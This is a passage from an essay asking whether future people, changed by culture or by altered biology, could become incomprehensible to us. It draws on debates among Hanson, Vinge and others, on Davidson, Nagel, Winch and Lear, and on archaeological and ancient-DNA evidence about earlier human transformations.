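One reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's post linking to the recording, offered a more concrete core than "happiness": children's laughter, music, dance, stories, spring sunshine on the skin, a good meal. Another replied that values adapt to new circumstances, with no obvious limit on where they end up. The first reader's list is better evidence for continuity than "happiness" because several items depend on having a human body, which doesn't change under the cultural view. People who still enjoyed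 all of them would be recognisable to us even if their laws and families made no sense at first.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further than Grace. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would get over the shock and find much to value in our world. He thinks most people from the past would, on reflection, also endorse most of our attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. In his view, much ancient worship was a practical bargain, so a worshipper of Apollo who learned that it no longer brought any benefit would give it up without much regret. Mowshowitz would even be mostly content with a future civilisation that spanned the galaxy and had the values of China in 2000 BC. He attributes this continuity to the physical and biological features that all humans share.

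Hanson objected that people don't hold their attitudes to marriage, war or death as bargains, and that argument rarely changes anyone's values. People mostly adjust to the world they find. That seems generally true, but it doesn't show that they can't understand unfamiliar values. Someone who comes to accept a new way of life by living in it has learned to understand it, perhaps better than someone who was argued into it.

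Nobody can test what an ancient Greek would say. In the third debate, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned a novel by Rebecca Goldstein in which Plato visits the present and picks up modern values almost at once. Aaronson found that speed implausible, but thought our world might seem ordinary to Plato after a decade. Hanson noted that many people would explain this by saying that Plato was human, as we are.

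If that explanation is right, it supports the altered-mind view. Shared biology would be what lets people catch up with one another across 2,400 years, and a change in biology might remove that ability. But the explanation is only a conjecture about an imaginary visitor, and during Plato's decade of study the world would go through another 500 years of change at Hanson's fiftyfold pace.

### Different values and incomprehensible people

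Hanson concludes that descendants will have different values, which is a much weaker claim than the cultural view that they could be incomprehensible. People can understand values they don't share, as his own examples show. When Mowshowitz asked what past people would dislike about the present, Hanson said that we have stopped worshipping their gods and honouring their family lines, that we talk back to our elders, and that we put romance before duty to the family. An ancestor could understand each of these changes in a minute or two, and would be upset as a result.

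Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, accepts Hanson's factual claims for the sake of argument, though he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancients would be on reflection. Carlsmith considers the possibility that human values, left alone, would drift until our descendants seemed as worthless to us as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. It seems to follow that anyone who cares whether the future is good should try to control it more. Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson, pointing out how glad we are that the Greeks did not fix our values for us.

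Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because anyone who exists is glad that nobody arranged for someone with other values to exist instead. He thinks the right test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection. One traditional answer is that they would, because someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he would come to agree. Hanson can't give that answer, since he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values.

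This dispute is about what we should do, but it is also relevant to whether we could understand our descendants. Carlsmith's worst case is a future that would horrify us even after we had reflected on it and fully understood it, which is possible only if we can understand the people in it. So even the most extreme version of Hanson's conclusion, in which our descendants' world has no value for us, is compatible with our understanding them fully.

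How much Hanson's argument supports the cultural view depends on what "incomprehensible" means. If it means that we can't predict our descendants, the argument supports the view a good deal, because fast changes in values would make them very hard to forecast, although Hanson does expect them to suit their circumstances. If it means that we can't imagine being them, the argument supports the view somewhat. A person raised without religion can explain a medieval nun's fear of damnation and still be unable to imagine feeling it. If it means that nobody could explain them to us, the argument gives no support by itself. Hanson probably wouldn't want it to, since he has argued separately that minds can understand minds quite unlike their own. The cultural view would also need the premise that enough changes in values and beliefs eventually remove the common ground that an explanation needs.

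### A singularity that has already happened

Some writers look for that much change in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argued that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the industrial revolution, and that it "was over by the close of 1918". He worked through a checklist. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably. It transformed human life, including "our ecology, mentality and social organization", and removed age-old limits of space and time. Markets and bureaucracies, which he saw as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, also appeared and kept expanding, and they treat people, including their own members, as disposable.

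Of the four criteria for a singularity, the checklist fits transformed human life and unpredictability well. It fits superintelligence less well, since Shalizi himself says that his markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". Vinge would say that superintelligence is essential and that it is missing here.

The list includes "mentality". If factories, schools and timetables changed how people think, the industrial revolution might satisfy the broad altered-mind view without any change in genes. But Shalizi only says that mentality changed, without explaining what the new mentality was or how anyone would measure it.

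The economic historian Brad DeLong, who agrees with Shalizi, describes a change that is easier to check. He writes that even in the oldest professions, the pattern of working life is now so different from our ancestors' as to be "almost unrecognizable". DeLong divides the change into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010, so in his account it continued for 92 years after Shalizi's singularity ended. Historians often disagree about dates, but the break was not sharp if two of its supporters disagree this much about when it ended.

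The idea is older than Shalizi's post. In his 1998 reply to critics, Vinge mentioned a very gentle singularity he called the Metaman scenario, in which human society and its machines gradually come to act as one large organism. He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference said they figured this version "had happened centuries ago". Vinge reported the remark without answering it. He ranked the Metaman scenario below both a sudden take-off and the possibility that no singularity would happen because people could never manage such complex software.

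In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), Masoud Makrehchi argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. This is a reason to disagree with both Shalizi and the audience member. It is more or less true of the industrial revolution, which was eventually followed by factory laws, sewers and trade unions. But the people who governed the new world had grown up in it, and the institutions they used were part of what had changed. Human affairs can therefore stop continuing in Ulam's sense even if what replaces them is governable.

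### Why nobody notices

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a different objection, aimed at Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote around 2006 and reposted twenty years later. He points out that an exponential curve has no special point. If a quantity doubles every 35 years, then in any year it is about seven times what it was a century earlier, and it seems to be shooting upwards just then. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800.

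Kelly is right that exponential growth has no special point, but the faster growth in Kremer's population model does have one, and its date is the same for every observer. Whether real technology has ever grown that way for long is a separate question.

His more important claim is that people living through a great transition cannot see it. He calls language "a singularity of sorts, as was writing", and says that the people who acquired them experienced no break. He imagines a caveman at a campfire who tells the others that they are all talking, but can't get them to see what he means. Writing is the better example for the cultural view because people invented it with the brains they already had, whereas the evolution of language probably also involved changes in the brain.

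If Kelly is right, the fact that nobody in 1850 felt human affairs come to an end is not evidence against Shalizi's thesis. But this makes the thesis harder to test, because if a transition feels smooth to the people living through it and those who come after find their own lives normal, only a comparison of life before and after can show that there was a break.

### New wants and a posthuman age

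Annalee Newitz makes such a comparison in Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. Newitz had met an enthusiast who believed that potato chips would taste ecstatically good after the singularity, and thought this showed a failure of imagination because it assumed that people with godlike technology would still want snacks. Past inventions that Newitz calls "Singularity-level", such as penicillin and industrial machinery, solved terrible problems and created unforeseen ones. Pamphlets of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries promised an age of leisure, but Friedrich Engels later saw the harm that factories and pollution had done to people in Manchester. Newitz argues that such technology changes the world until "the things our ancestors wanted are not the same things we want".

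This argument takes up von Neumann's worry that the interests of humanity may change, but its examples don't show a deep change. Newitz says that we now want to undo the damage from industry and from penicillin, which bred resistant bacteria. People want this because they want clean air and healthy children, and a villager in 1750 wanted healthy children too. In Grace's terms, these are new instrumental wants that serve an old core. Newitz also overstates the case by writing that penicillin left us just as vulnerable to disease as before. Even with resistance, bacterial infections kill far fewer people than they did a century ago.

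In a 2025 essay, which Asia Times reprinted, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that the industrial revolution was the most important thing that had ever happened to our species. He argues that a second great change is under way and that we now seem to be entering "a posthuman age". In his account, people have fewer children and live online, but nobody has an engineered body.

As countries grew richer, birth rates typically fell from between five and seven children per woman to between 1.4 and two. They have fallen further over the past decade, and Smith attributes the new decline mainly to people who never form couples or have children. A rich country needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its population stable. At one child per woman, each generation would be a little under half the size of the one before, and after three generations about a ninth would be left. Smith suspects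 that phones and social media caused the recent decline, because it began in every region at about the same time, but he admits that the evidence is mostly correlational.

He also thinks that the internet is turning individuals into parts of a collective. He cites a survey that found the average American spends 6 hours and 40 minutes a day online. People look up how to repair a house instead of working it out, and the protest movements of the 2010s drew crowds without a leader equivalent to Martin Luther King. He sees asking a chatbot a question as drawing on the stored effort of everyone who ever wrote, and he cites early research on how this affects the user's own thinking.

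If all this continues, it would change human life about as much as Smith says. Human affairs would not continue as before in a world of a few ageing megacities with hardly any children. But that world would not be hard to understand. Smith describes it in a few pages, and a reader can easily imagine being lonely in it. He seems to see this, because he ends by suggesting that we may be no stranger than our grandparents would have seemed to their own grandparents on the farm.

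### Reading the people on both sides

Smith's ending comes close to how a defender of the altered-mind view would answer all these writers. The changes were enormous, but we can still understand people who lived before and after them. Anyone who reads the language can understand a farmer's letter about a dead child, whether he wrote it in 1750 or 1918. The defender would say that people remained intelligible to one another through the largest upheaval in recorded history because their minds stayed the same, and that a real break would require different minds.

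A weakness of this answer is that it relies on our success in understanding our ancestors, which is only indirect evidence about the cultural view's concern, whether people can understand their descendants. We understand the farmer of 1750 partly because we have his letters, historians who explain them, and ideas that grew out of his. He had no such help in understanding us.

Small changes can also add up. Every generation of Italians could talk to its parents, yet a Roman from the time of Augustus could not follow a conversation in modern Rome. This required only cultural change, not biological change. If values and ideas can change in the same way, then Smith's grandparents and their grandparents might all have understood each other, while people separated by many more generations did not.

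But the Roman could learn Italian, probably in a year or two, and a patient teacher could then give him the other information and practice he lacks. The strongest version of the cultural view requires a way of life that an intelligent adult with the same kind of brain could not learn to understand, however long the teaching lasted. Neither Hanson's premises nor the industrial revolution provides an example.

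## What it takes for one mind to understand another

An ancient Roman who had learned Italian might follow every explanation of modern Rome and still be unable to predict what its people would do next, or to imagine caring about what they care about. Whether he understands them depends on what we mean by understanding. Future people might likewise be "incomprehensible" in any of three senses: we could not predict what they would do, nobody (including them) could explain it, or we could not imagine seeing things as they do.

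### A farmer and a goldfish at the stock exchange

Suppose a farmer from an English village in 1700 visits a modern stock exchange, where computers match buyers with sellers in a fraction of a second. He cannot predict tomorrow's prices, but neither can most of the people who work there. He can still predict some things, for instance that the traders will stop to eat and that a man who has just lost his savings will be miserable.

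Explaining the exchange to the farmer would take time, but there is no obvious obstacle. Merchants in London were trading company shares in 1700, so a teacher could start with part-ownership of a ship and describe the computer as a very fast clerk with lists of buyers and sellers. It is less clear whether the farmer could imagine being a trader. He knows greed and the fear that a bad harvest will ruin him, but not what it is like to watch a pension rise and fall on a screen, though a year's work at the exchange would probably teach him.

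A goldfish in a tank in the same building can learn to expect food when someone approaches. It will never understand an explanation of what a share is, and presumably it cannot imagine being a trader or anyone else. A biologist who studies the goldfish can predict most of what it does and understand a colleague's explanation of why, but she has no idea what it is like to be a goldfish.

| Who is trying to understand whom | Can they predict? | Could someone explain? | Can they imagine being the other? |
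|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer and a trader | Everyday behaviour, but not prices | Yes, with time | Partly, and better after working there |
| The goldfish and a trader | Only feeding | No | No, as far as anyone knows |
| The biologist and the goldfish | Mostly | Yes | No |

### Vinge's goldfish

Vinge, who thought superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity, believed posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to a goldfish. He was still using the comparison ten years after the 1998 debate, when he remarked in an interview, printed in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

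In the debate that Hanson organised, he objected that the comparison with goldfish puts all creatures on a single ladder of intelligence, where none can understand anything much higher up. He thought the important difference was whether a creature has general language. Animals have impressive particular skills but can barely abstract from their experience or pass it on, whereas a creature with general language can consider almost any claim. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, so we can infer little from their failure about how we would fare with posthumans. Hanson expected that people could learn any new concepts they needed, and pointed to how much they had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought. Quantum computers are a little too easy as a test, since people came up with the idea themselves and had the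 theory before they built the machine.

Bostrom thought we could predict a fair amount about posthumans, even if we could not imagine some of their experiences. They would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, for example, and if several of them competed, we could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. If they were going to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might know this in advance and still have no idea how that pleasure would feel. Bostrom allowed that in this sense they could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

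The physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's word "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and thought the claim ridiculous even on that reading. If the future were completely unpredictable, we would have no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was a very good bet. We can also rule some things out. Posthumans, however clever, will not build a device that copies an unknown quantum state, because two groups of physicists showed in 1982 that no device can do this. They needed only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

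Nielsen was less sure that anyone could forecast politics or economics after such a change, and he added that understanding something does not imply being able to predict it. A stock trader, for example, may understand a market without being able to predict its prices.

Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. In that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, but would receive extraordinarily good intuitions from a vast unconscious. We could talk to such a creature as an equal, but it might be unable to explain its best ideas, just as people cannot explain how they recognise a face.

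Hanson replied that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and he granted that radically different styles of thinking were possible. Their remaining disagreement was largely about timing. Hanson wrote that most people would agree that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to envision, whereas Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

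### Explanations too long for one person

Hanson conceded that an individual may be able to handle only so much complexity, but he denied that humanity as a whole has such a limit, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. It is worth asking how far this gets us. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours every day for sixty years would read

300 × 60 × 8 × 365 × 60 ≈ 3.2 billion words.

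If a posthuman's explanation of itself were three trillion words long, about a thousand people could divide it up and read it all in a lifetime. They could check it for mistakes and answer questions about it by asking whoever had read the relevant part. But each person would know only about a thousandth of it, and probably none of them would understand the posthuman.

A good summary would help if the explanation has one. People already use a similar method to get around the limits of working memory, which holds only about four unrelated items at once. A chess player sees a familiar arrangement of six pieces as a single item, and a mathematician writes one symbol for a long expression. This works when the material contains patterns. But a mind might choose between two plans by weighing a million considerations, all of which affect one another. It could tell us any of them, and we could agree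 with each, without seeing why together they favour one plan. Similarly, a clerk who worked through a chess program's calculations by hand would arrive at a strong move without knowing why it was good.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the debate, compared such differences to those between a computer with a large memory and one with a small memory, which are far more alike than a computer and a wristwatch. This is true in principle, because a small computer can do whatever a large one can if somebody keeps supplying it with storage and time. But a person has only one lifetime, so although Hanson's reply shows that we do not share the goldfish's problem, we could still have a different one.

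Length is much less of a worry with descendants who have our biology. Each would have a human memory and lifespan, and would learn their way of life from birth in twenty or thirty years, so whatever one of them understands must fit into a human mind. A baby from our time who grew up among them would presumably become one of them. An adult would find it harder, because adults have habits to unlearn and are worse than children at picking up some things, such as the sounds of a foreign language. Much about their world might also be incomprehensible to any one of them, just as it would be to us.

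This is a serious difficulty for the strongest version of the cultural view. To overcome it, a defender would have to find something that people can learn only in childhood and without which nobody could explain the rest.

### Languages nobody can translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Davidson argued against the idea that two groups might think so differently that nothing one group said would make sense to the other. A conceptual scheme is a way of sorting experience into kinds, and Davidson treated having a scheme as having a language. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences were mostly true but which we could not translate at all.

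He argued that we can make no sense of this, because our grasp of truth in a language depends on translation. To say what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, we have to say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and in doing so we translate it. Without a translation, we have no idea what we mean by calling the alien sentences true.

Translation can partly fail, but only against a background of agreement. Davidson's example is a friend who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but differ in where the smaller one stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, we conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can tell this only because we assume he sees the same boat and believes much the same things about the sea. With complete strangers, we have to assume even more agreement,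 and "count them right in most matters", before we can identify any disagreement.

If Davidson is right, we could at least partly explain descendants who differed from us only in culture. They would talk, partly about food, weather and other people. Davidson does not mention biology in his argument, so it also covers altered descendants, provided that we can recognise what they do as speech. That is a big condition, because if they exchanged thoughts directly between brains, we might not notice that they were communicating.

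Davidson also considered a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything, since we might have misunderstood them. That is a fair question about Saturnians, but it is less persuasive about a chain of generations like the one from Latin to Italian, which could exist even if nobody at one end could check the other.

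According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel opposed the thesis that if something exists, someone with mental capacities like ours could conceive that it exists. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel asked his readers to think about people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They have language and can think abstractly, but they presumably could not understand general relativity, however patiently someone explained it. If one of them concluded that nothing lies beyond their understanding, he would be wrong, and we may be wrong to conclude the same about ourselves.

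The comparison with these permanent nine-year-olds is much better than the one with goldfish, because Hanson's reply does not refute it. It supports the altered-mind view by suggesting that descendants whose abilities exceed ours could become unexplainable to us, but it gives no reason to think the same of people with our own abilities.

One of Davidson's targets was Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who called successive scientific theories incommensurable, meaning that no one could state both in a common vocabulary. In a 1970 passage that Davidson quotes, Kuhn wrote that scientists keep words such as "force", "mass" and "element" through a revolution but attach them to nature in new ways. Before Copernicus, for example, astronomers used "planet" for the sun and the moon but not for the Earth. Davidson observed that Kuhn described the old theories brilliantly, and in modern language.

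Kuhn later answered that explaining a theory is different from translating it. A historian learns the old vocabulary from examples, much as a child does, and then teaches it to readers, even where modern science has no equivalent word. This seems right, and it makes incommensurability mainly a problem for prediction. We can't state our descendants' theories in advance if we lack the words, but they could teach us them. That teaching might fail if our descendants were altered. A student of ancient astronomy can look at the same sky as Ptolemy, but if our descendants had a new sense, we would have to learn some of their words the way a person blind from birth learns the word "red".

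### Birth, death and sex

In 1964 the British philosopher Peter Winch asked how outsiders could understand the Azande of central Africa, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to a chicken and seeing whether it died. Winch thought Europeans, who tended to regard this as bad science, were forcing it into one of their own categories. *Synopsis of Winch* quotes a passage in which he wrote that we have no category much like Zande magic, and that "the onus is on us to extend our understanding" to make room for it.

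Winch started from what he called limiting notions, chiefly birth, death and sexual relations. Every human society has to give these some meaning, so an outsider who watches an unfamiliar ceremony can at least ask what meaning it lets people give to a death. *Winch and Wittgenstein* (2008) objects that we must understand what a people count as agreeing with reality before we can understand what they find significant in life. A widow who believes that a witch killed her husband is accusing somebody as well as grieving, and an outsider who sees only the grief misses the accusation. Limiting notions still give the outsider a place to start, but the objection shows that they are not enough for a full understanding.

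Descendants with our biology would give us the same starting point, because they would have parents, fall ill and die, whatever they believed about these things. Winch's method would give us no starting point with people who did not age, kept spare copies of themselves, and made new people without sex or pregnancy. This would be true even if they were no cleverer than we are. We could still follow Davidson's method and start with the objects around us. So Winch's argument supports the human-change requirement in a way that Vinge's does not, because it depends on how people live rather than on how intelligent they are.

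### Being a bat

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argued that we can take up another creature's point of view only if we are "sufficiently similar" to it. Most bats perceive the world by sonar, detecting the echoes of their own high-pitched shrieks. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, but imagining having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day only tells a person what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

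Similarity between minds comes in degrees. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and Nagel thought that someone who knew what this was like might be able to roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like. He noted that the problem also arises between people, since he could not imagine the experience of a person deaf and blind from birth, and presumably that person could not imagine his.

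Our descendants can therefore be partly unimaginable to us without belonging to a new species. But Nagel's human example depends on a difference in the senses, which culture does not change. If our descendants had the same kind of eyes, ears and nerves as us, we would know most of the ingredients of their experience, even if they combined them in ways we found bizarre. If they had a new sense, or could merge their minds with others, we would lack some of those ingredients.

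Nagel's argument implies that we could not imagine what altered descendants experience, but they might still be able to explain part of it to us. Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology", a set of concepts that would describe the structure of an experience to those who cannot have it. He thought it might tell a person blind from birth much more about seeing than comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet", though something would always be missing. Descendants with a new sense might similarly be able to tell us which things they can distinguish with it and which seem alike, though we still would not know how any of it felt.

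### After the buffalo

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, could no longer make sense of their own lives, although their biology had not changed. They had lived by hunting buffalo and fighting neighbouring tribes, especially the Sioux. In the 1880s, with the buffalo nearly gone, they moved to a reservation. The philosopher Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) begins with a remark by their chief, Plenty Coups, that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". Plenty Coups lived for decades afterwards, farmed and negotiated with politicians in Washington, so in the ordinary sense a great deal happened.

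Lear suggests that he may have meant it almost literally. A Crow warrior could plant a decorated stick, called a coup-stick, in the ground during a battle to mark a place from which he would not retreat. This was among the bravest things he could do. After the fighting had ended for good, a man could still push the stick into the ground, but this no longer committed him to holding his position in battle. Lear argues that hunting and war had given a point even to ordinary acts such as cooking a meal, so when both were gone, nothing anyone did counted as an event in the kind of life the Crow knew how to live. Lear acknowledges that the remark may simply express grief, and two words are limited evidence for his interpretation.

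If Lear's reading is right, this is the best example so far for the cultural view. A young Crow in 1840 could have imagined defeat or starvation, but probably not a life in which the familiar ways of being brave no longer existed. Yet the change could be explained. Lear explains the old life to readers who have never hunted, and Plenty Coups understood what ploughs and fences were for. He had lost a way of seeing his own actions as part of a good life, and more information would not have restored it. The same could happen to people today if they found themselves among their descendants, whether those descendants had altered bodies or only different customs.

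Lear calls Plenty Coups's hope "radical" because the chief believed something good would come for the Crow before they had the concepts to say what it would be. As a boy he had dreamed of a chickadee, a bird that survives by listening and learning from others, and the elders took the dream as advice for the tribe. He later urged young Crow to go to school.

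## What fossils, genes and economic growth show about earlier transformations

The Crow lost their way of life within a few decades, while their bodies and brains stayed as they were. It is harder to tell whether biology changed in the largest transformations of the human past. People began to make ornaments and pictures, took up farming much later, and built factories within the last three centuries. Changes in bodies or brains each time would support the altered-mind view, but if people remade their lives several times with much the same biology, the cultural view looks stronger.

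### The dispute over modern behaviour

The archaeologist Richard Klein made the best-known case for a biological cause in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins* (Klein, 1995). He began by observing that modern skeletons evolved in Africa between 150,000 and 50,000 years ago, but that the people who had them at first left behind much the same things as the Neanderthals did in Europe. Between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, people began to carve bone and ivory into standard shapes, make undisputed art, and carry large amounts of good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres. They also started fishing and settled the coldest parts of Eurasia.

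Klein thought the simplest explanation was that the fully modern brain had just evolved. He argued from precedent, because the earliest stone tools he knew of appeared some 2.5 million years ago, at about the time brains began to grow. Archaeologists have since found tools 3.3 million years old (Key, 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*), so that match is now looser. But brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago, so a later change would have to be in how the brain was organised, and Klein admitted that fossil skulls show very little of that. He proposed "a selectively advantageous genetic mutation" as the cause in a passage from 2000, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) reprints.

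Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in the same year with "The revolution that wasn't". According to their abstract, in the same MIT OpenCourseWare handout, archaeologists had viewed Africa with a European bias. Bone tools, long-distance trade, ground pigment and decoration all appear there tens of thousands of years before Klein's date, at sites far apart in space and time. A single mutation should have produced them more or less together. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa gradually assembled this set of practices and later took it to other continents.

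McBrearty and Brooks gave biology a role alongside culture. They noted that the new technology began at about the same time as a new kind of fossil, which they thought might belong to our own species, and so they linked the origin of our species to the tools of 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. They disagree with Klein partly about which biological change mattered. Project Syndicate's *Did humans invent modernity* challenges both views. It argues that if biology had mainly determined the new behaviour, complex technology and art should be evident at African sites from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago, soon after modern anatomy appeared. Instead, the innovations appear gradually between 300,000 and 20,000 years ago, inside and outside Africa.

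Recent finds mostly support the slow build-up. Between 100,000 and 75,000 years ago, people at Blombos Cave in South Africa cut patterns into pieces of ochre, an iron-rich rock that they also ground into pigment. *Palaeoproteomic investigation of archaeological sediments associated with ochre use* (2026) describes the patterned pieces as "arguably" symbolic. A hand stencil in a cave in Sulawesi, Indonesia, is at least 67,800 years old, according to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026). People were therefore making pictures thousands of kilometres from Africa well before Klein's date for the first undisputed art anywhere. However, a faint stencil on a ceiling would not meet Klein's strict test for such claims, which requires "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects" from deep, sealed layers.

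*Evidence for symbolic use of ochre by Micoquian Neanderthals in Crimea* (2025) argues that Neanderthals also gave ochre a meaning, and describes ochre use growing slowly over at least 400,000 years among several human species. Christian (2026), in *Turquie : Néandertal et Homo sapiens passent, les traditions demeurent*, describes a Turkish cave where Neanderthals and then *Homo sapiens* left very similar traces, so the way of life there stayed the same even though the biology changed. A defender of Klein could say that a capacity leaves no trace until somebody uses it, and that the newcomers had no need to live differently. If so, tools cannot show when the capacity arose either.

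The idea of a late mutation also faces a genetic difficulty. *Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition* (2026) describes our species as originating across the whole of Africa, in partly separate populations that occasionally interbred. The earliest fossils date from about 286,000 years ago in the north and 259,000 in the south. A mutation that arose in one group 50,000 years ago would have had to spread through all the others to reach everyone alive today, and geneticists have found that such complete sweeps are rare in human evolution, though not impossible. Many small genetic changes could also have altered the brain without any one of them standing out. Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness this way in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), where he traces language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain.

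In November 2025, *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* called the old list of "modern behaviours" largely discredited. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* argues that archaeologists should stop dividing early members of our species into archaic and modern people. Neither point rules out a change in the brain, but without the list, Klein's theory loses its main evidence for when that change happened.

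### Long skulls and round skulls

Skulls show a late change in brain shape. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) used CT scans of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls to make digital casts of the space inside, and compared them with those of 89 present-day people. The oldest fossils are about 315,000 years old, according to Archaeology Magazine's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018). Four are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old, and the rest between 36,000 and 8,000. The oldest brains were already within today's range of sizes, but they were long, like those of Neanderthals. Only fossils younger than about 35,000 years had the round shape that everyone has now.

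The team concluded that brains became round gradually and reached their present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The range is wide because the sample has no skull from the nearly 80,000 years between the second and third groups, so the last part of the change could have been slow throughout that time or quick at either end. The range includes Klein's date, but also those of the Blombos ochre and the Sulawesi stencil.

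Simon Neubauer explains why the shape might matter in his account of the work, *The evolution of modern human brain organization*. The rounding comes from bulging in the parietal areas, which help integrate different kinds of information, and in the cerebellum, which is involved in movement and language. Babies are still born with rather long heads, and their brains become round within a few months around birth, while the wiring is forming. Neubauer says large brains and modern faces both existed long before the rounding began, in answer to some colleagues who thought the skull became round only because large brains had to fit above small faces.

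So early brain development may well have changed. But he also writes that casts are "mute about internal brain organization", and that a change in the shape of these areas does not necessarily mean their function changed. The title of the Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* goes further than that.

Even where bodies and behaviour clearly changed together, the behaviour may have come first. In Key's example, people who cut and pounded their food with stone tools chewed less, so small teeth and jaws stopped being a handicap and could evolve. The order is less certain for hands. A small spur on one of the bones in the palm steadies the hand when it grips something heavy. The oldest human hand bone known to have the spur is 1.42 million years old, and the oldest hand-axes are about 1.75 million. The spur may have made hand-axes practical, or generations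 of hand-axe use may have favoured the spur, and Key thinks there are too few fossils to say. A change in the brain could raise the same problem, because children who learned well would have had an advantage in a group that already taught its children a great deal.

### Whether the brain stopped changing

Some researchers think the human brain stopped changing biologically long before farming. *A Second Human Singularity?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports a claim that this happened 60,000 to 70,000 years ago and that human abilities kept growing for other reasons. In this account, people had begun to recognise that others have minds, and their working memory had grown, so they became much better at teaching and learning. Each generation then started with more knowledge and could learn even more. Cumulative culture is this build-up of knowledge and skill over generations,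 beyond what one person could invent. The post suggests that human development may have had its own singularity.

If the claim is true, it supports the cultural view more directly than any fossil does. But the date cannot come from skulls, because Neubauer's sample has none from that period. A better argument for the date is that people on every continent have much the same mental abilities, and their ancestors were already spreading across the world by about 50,000 years ago. The shared abilities are therefore probably at least that old. This argument does not show whether brains changed in smaller ways afterwards.

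The story also begins with cognitive changes, recognising other minds and holding more in memory, which may have been biological too. Someone who holds the altered-mind view can accept all of it and say that new minds came first and culture followed. The disagreement is then about the long period afterwards, when people moved from caves to cities.

The physicist Freeman Dyson gave a similar account in *Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2019). He wrote that culture replaced biology as the driving force about 50,000 years ago, though later in the essay he says the shift was complete only with farming, about 10,000 years ago. He estimated that culture can work a thousand times faster than biology. Our species took some 200,000 years to evolve from its African origin to its present form, while culture took about 200 years to turn farmers into city-dwellers.

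### Genes after the start of farming

Evolution did not stop when culture sped up. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, a study from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They added 6,438 modern people for comparison. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants they fitted the equation

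ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s·t + g,

where p is how common the variant is, t is time, α is a constant and s is the strength of selection. The last term, g, is whatever the relatedness of the people in the sample already predicts. Newcomers bring their own genes, so migration can make a variant more common without any selection, and g is there to absorb that. If s still differs clearly from zero, the variant has risen or fallen steadily in a way that migration and chance do not explain.

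The team found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, compared with at most 21 in any earlier study of this kind. The typical strength of selection was 0.86% per two generations, or 58 years. At that strength, a variant with a frequency of 10% would reach about 33% in ten thousand years.

Many of the clearest cases concern disease and skin colour. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to about 20% frequency in 4,000 years, presumably because it protected against some infection. Selection on immune and metabolic traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, and the team suggests new diets, larger populations and closer contact with farm animals as reasons. In these cases, cultural change probably came before genetic change.

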